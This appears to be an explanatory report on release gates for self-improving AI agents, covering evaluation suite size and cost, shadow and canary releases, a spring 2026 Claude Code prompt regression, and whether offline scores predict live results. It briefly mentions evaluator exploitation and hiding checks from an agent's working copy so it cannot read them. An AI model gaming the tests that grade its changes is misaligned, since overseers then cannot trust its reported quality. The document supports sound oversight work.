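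Google's rule is that whatever proposes a change must not grade it, and the audits of evaluator exploitation support this separation. In *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, Melnyk and Dai (2026) describe a tool in which a coding agent plans the tests and suggests fixes, a separate Google service scores them, and a person approves the plan. They advise trusting differences between runs more than any single score.

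One example is a travel planner that sometimes ignored a customer's changes to a trip. Before running any tests, the coding agent proposed a separate measure for ignored changes, because a general quality score would blend them with other criteria. It then generated 25 synthetic conversations. In one, the customer asked for dorm rooms at a particular hostel, and the travel planner repeated its earlier results. This conversation failed on the separate measure but still received a general score of 0.80. After a fix, the rate of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%.

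Those percentages probably represent very few conversations. Melnyk and Dai mention four failures, which would be 21% of 19 conversations, and 5% would be one failure in about 20. If the same conversations ran before and after the fix, three more passed afterward. Three improvements with no regressions would occur by chance one time in eight. The rule was to act if the failure rate exceeded 20%, so with one fewer failure they would not have acted.

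Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, gives the most specific instructions. It tells teams to collect 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and write checks for each. The suite should run every night and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, skills or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). A change that lowers the pass rate needs a review before it merges. After each production incident, the team responsible should write a new test case.

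In one example from an insurer, the instructions tell the agent not to log the contents of responses, and a later edit deletes that line to save space. An existing privacy script misses the customer's name and phone number because they are in a free-text field and the script checks only fields labelled as personal data. A check written for this task finds them and blocks the edit. The setup also removes the checks from the agent's working copy of the code so that the agent can't read them.

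A suite of this size is suited to catching obvious failures like that one, but less suited to detecting small changes in quality. The example requires every case to pass by default, which causes false alarms when some cases are flaky. Anthropic allows a lower threshold.

None of this guidance includes a comparison between teams that followed it and teams that didn't. The three companies broadly agree on testing changes before release, but they all sell tools for that testing.

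### What a gate costs to run

Snowflake, which sells a data platform with built-in agents, gives the clearest prices for evaluation, in a guide that uses a fictional lender and synthetic data. Running the guide's 40-question suite once costs about $12 at list price, or 30 cents per question. A single metric accounts for 65% of the spending on judging models. Checking which tools the agent chose doesn't require a judging model.

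That check is also among the most useful. On 8 of the 40 questions, the first version gave the right answer but took the wrong path through its tools. A second version, with more detailed instructions, fixed four targeted failures but made retrieval worse in two groups of questions. Its average for correct answers changed by only 0.024, and averages varied by 0.03 between identical runs, so the average alone wasn't enough to tell the new version from a rerun of the old one. A gate that scores each group of questions separately could detect the damage, but with so few questions per group, it would also need repeated runs.

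At 30 cents per question, the larger suites that careful comparisons require are affordable for many companies, though not trivial:

| Task | Questions run | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| One version on 40 questions | 40 | $12 |
| Five identical runs, to measure noise | 200 | $60 |
| Two versions on 370 questions, for a 5-point margin | 740 | $220 |
| Search of 20 rounds with four candidates each, on 40 questions | 3,200 | $960 |
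| Two versions on 2,300 questions, for a 2-point margin | 4,600 | $1,380 |

Time may matter more than money to a team that tests every merge. Maiorano's gate took a median of about seven minutes per run, and each additional case added six seconds. At that rate, 2,300 cases would take nearly four hours per version unless the team ran them in parallel. These figures don't include the work of writing cases and checking the graders. Snowflake's guide computed every expected answer directly from the database, which takes little work only when the right answer is a number in a table.

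### From the gate to users

After a candidate passes the evaluation suite, a team can first run it in shadow mode, where it receives copies of live requests but users see only the incumbent's answers. This reveals requests missing from the suite without exposing users to the candidate's bad answers. Shadow mode works well for an agent that only reads data. An agent that books hotels can't make real bookings in shadow mode, so the team has to simulate the booking system, and the candidate's later steps then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

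A canary release measures real outcomes by giving the candidate to a small share of users. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, 1% of them go to the candidate, and the candidate's true success rate is 87% instead of the incumbent's 90%. Detecting that drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 670 requests, or roughly a week. In that time the candidate would cause about 20 extra failures, compared with about 2,000 if everyone had received it. The calculation assumes the team can tell whether each request succeeded. In many products, the team can only guess from complaints and repeated questions.

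Monitoring continues after the full release. Google's evaluation service lets a team score a sample of live conversations with the same metrics it used before release, and sends an alert if scores drift. Using the same metrics makes the scores easier to compare, but any kind of failure the graders missed before release will also be missed in production. Google charges for the judging model's calls, so scoring only a sample costs less.

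Snowflake's *Best Practices for Evaluating Cortex Agents* recommends fixing the judging model's version, prompt and thresholds. Otherwise, a score may change even when the agent hasn't.

Rollback works only for what the team has versioned. In Snowflake's lending example, saving a new version of the agent makes it the default, so a team that doesn't pin the old version could deploy the new one before testing it. A second guide, on automated releases, tests an agent on ten questions and promotes it only if it passes. But the release process replaces the shared description of the data before the tests run, so if the new agent fails, the old one stays in place but uses the new description. Snowflake warns that this setup is for demonstration and doesn't isolate production.

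### A change that passed and made the product worse

Anthropic's internal tests missed a harmful edit to Claude Code's prompt. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make the coding agent less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. The other two changes that degraded the product that spring were a lower default for how much the model reasons and a caching bug.

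Anthropic reported that its tests and internal use did not initially reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to reflect a general, inconsistent decline and were hard to distinguish from normal variation. According to InfoQ (2026), many staff used different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes.

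Detecting a 3-point drop in the pass rate depends on the number of cases in the suite as well as their variety. When two versions get different results on 15% of cases, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,000 cases to detect such a drop 80% of the time. With 50 cases, the top of Anthropic's recommended range, it would detect the drop about one time in seven. At Snowflake's prices, running both versions on 1,000 cases would cost about $600, which is little for a widely used product.

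Stella Laurenzo analysed records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from real use and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her findings, but a team could monitor changes in the order of an agent's actions without knowing whether each task succeeded.

Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, separately for each model, and to have more staff use public builds. It will also release changes gradually, with a waiting period before they reach more users. Gradual release would have limited the number of people affected, though a 3-point drop could still take days to notice.

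### Turning failures into test cases

Adding past failures to the evaluation suite keeps known faults from returning unnoticed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) distinguishes offline suites, which catch known failures, from monitoring, which finds new ones.

A suite built this way can come to track only past failures. The deployed version has usually been fixed until it passes each new case, so the pass rate approaches 100% and no longer distinguishes between versions. It also stops measuring how well the agent handles ordinary requests, because the cases no longer resemble them. Anthropic advises adding new cases as old ones become less useful. A team can also keep incident cases in a separate regression set and draw the main suite at random from recent requests.

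Incident cases can also make a useless fix look good. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time at random on every kind of request, and the team collects 50 of those failures. On a rerun, the unchanged agent would pass about 45 of them. If the team edits the prompt before rerunning the cases, the edit appears to have fixed 90% of the incidents. The team can prevent this mistake by running the incumbent several times on each new case before editing anything.

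### Do offline scores predict live results?

A gate is useful only if changes that score better offline also tend to do better with users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that a grader can agree with people about individual answers and still fail to predict which changes will help. To test whether a grader predicts this, a team needs a record of past changes with the offline gain and live result for each. Schultzberg uses such a record to derive a rule for whether to release a change, drop it or test it in a live experiment. When he applied the rule to 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the offline scores predicted the live results only weakly, and the rule sent every change to a live experiment. None of these changes involved an agent, so the result doesn't show that test suites for agents predict equally badly.

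*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares several models' offline scores with results from live experiments in two phases of development. In one phase, the correlation between an offline score and the number of suggestions users dismissed had a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09. In the other, the interval ran from −0.92 to +0.34, so even the direction of the correlation was uncertain. Another relationship changed sign between phases. The paper treats these results as hypotheses and doesn't claim that the offline scores can rank models for release.

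*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger link between offline scores and live results. Its agent proposed strategies for live product experiments, and a separate model scored them offline. The overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with live results and would rank a helpful strategy above a harmful one about 87% of the time. But the model scored the agent's proposals, not new versions of the agent.

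Even an accurate suite can rank two versions wrongly if users adapt to them. If a new version handles long requests better, people may start sending longer requests than the old suite contains. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that an offline comparison on a fixed set of requests is guaranteed to give the same ranking as a live experiment only if the way each version changes what users ask meets certain conditions. A team that can't justify those conditions needs to run the live experiment.

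No published study appears to have compared a gate's decisions about a self-improving agent with what happened after release. A team could begin by comparing the regressions its gate catches with those it finds in production, as Anthropic suggests. If the gate caught 12 and users found 8 more, it caught at most 60%, since other regressions may remain unnoticed. This count leaves out good changes that the gate rejected. To measure those, the team would have to release some rejected candidates that had passed every safety test to a small share of users.
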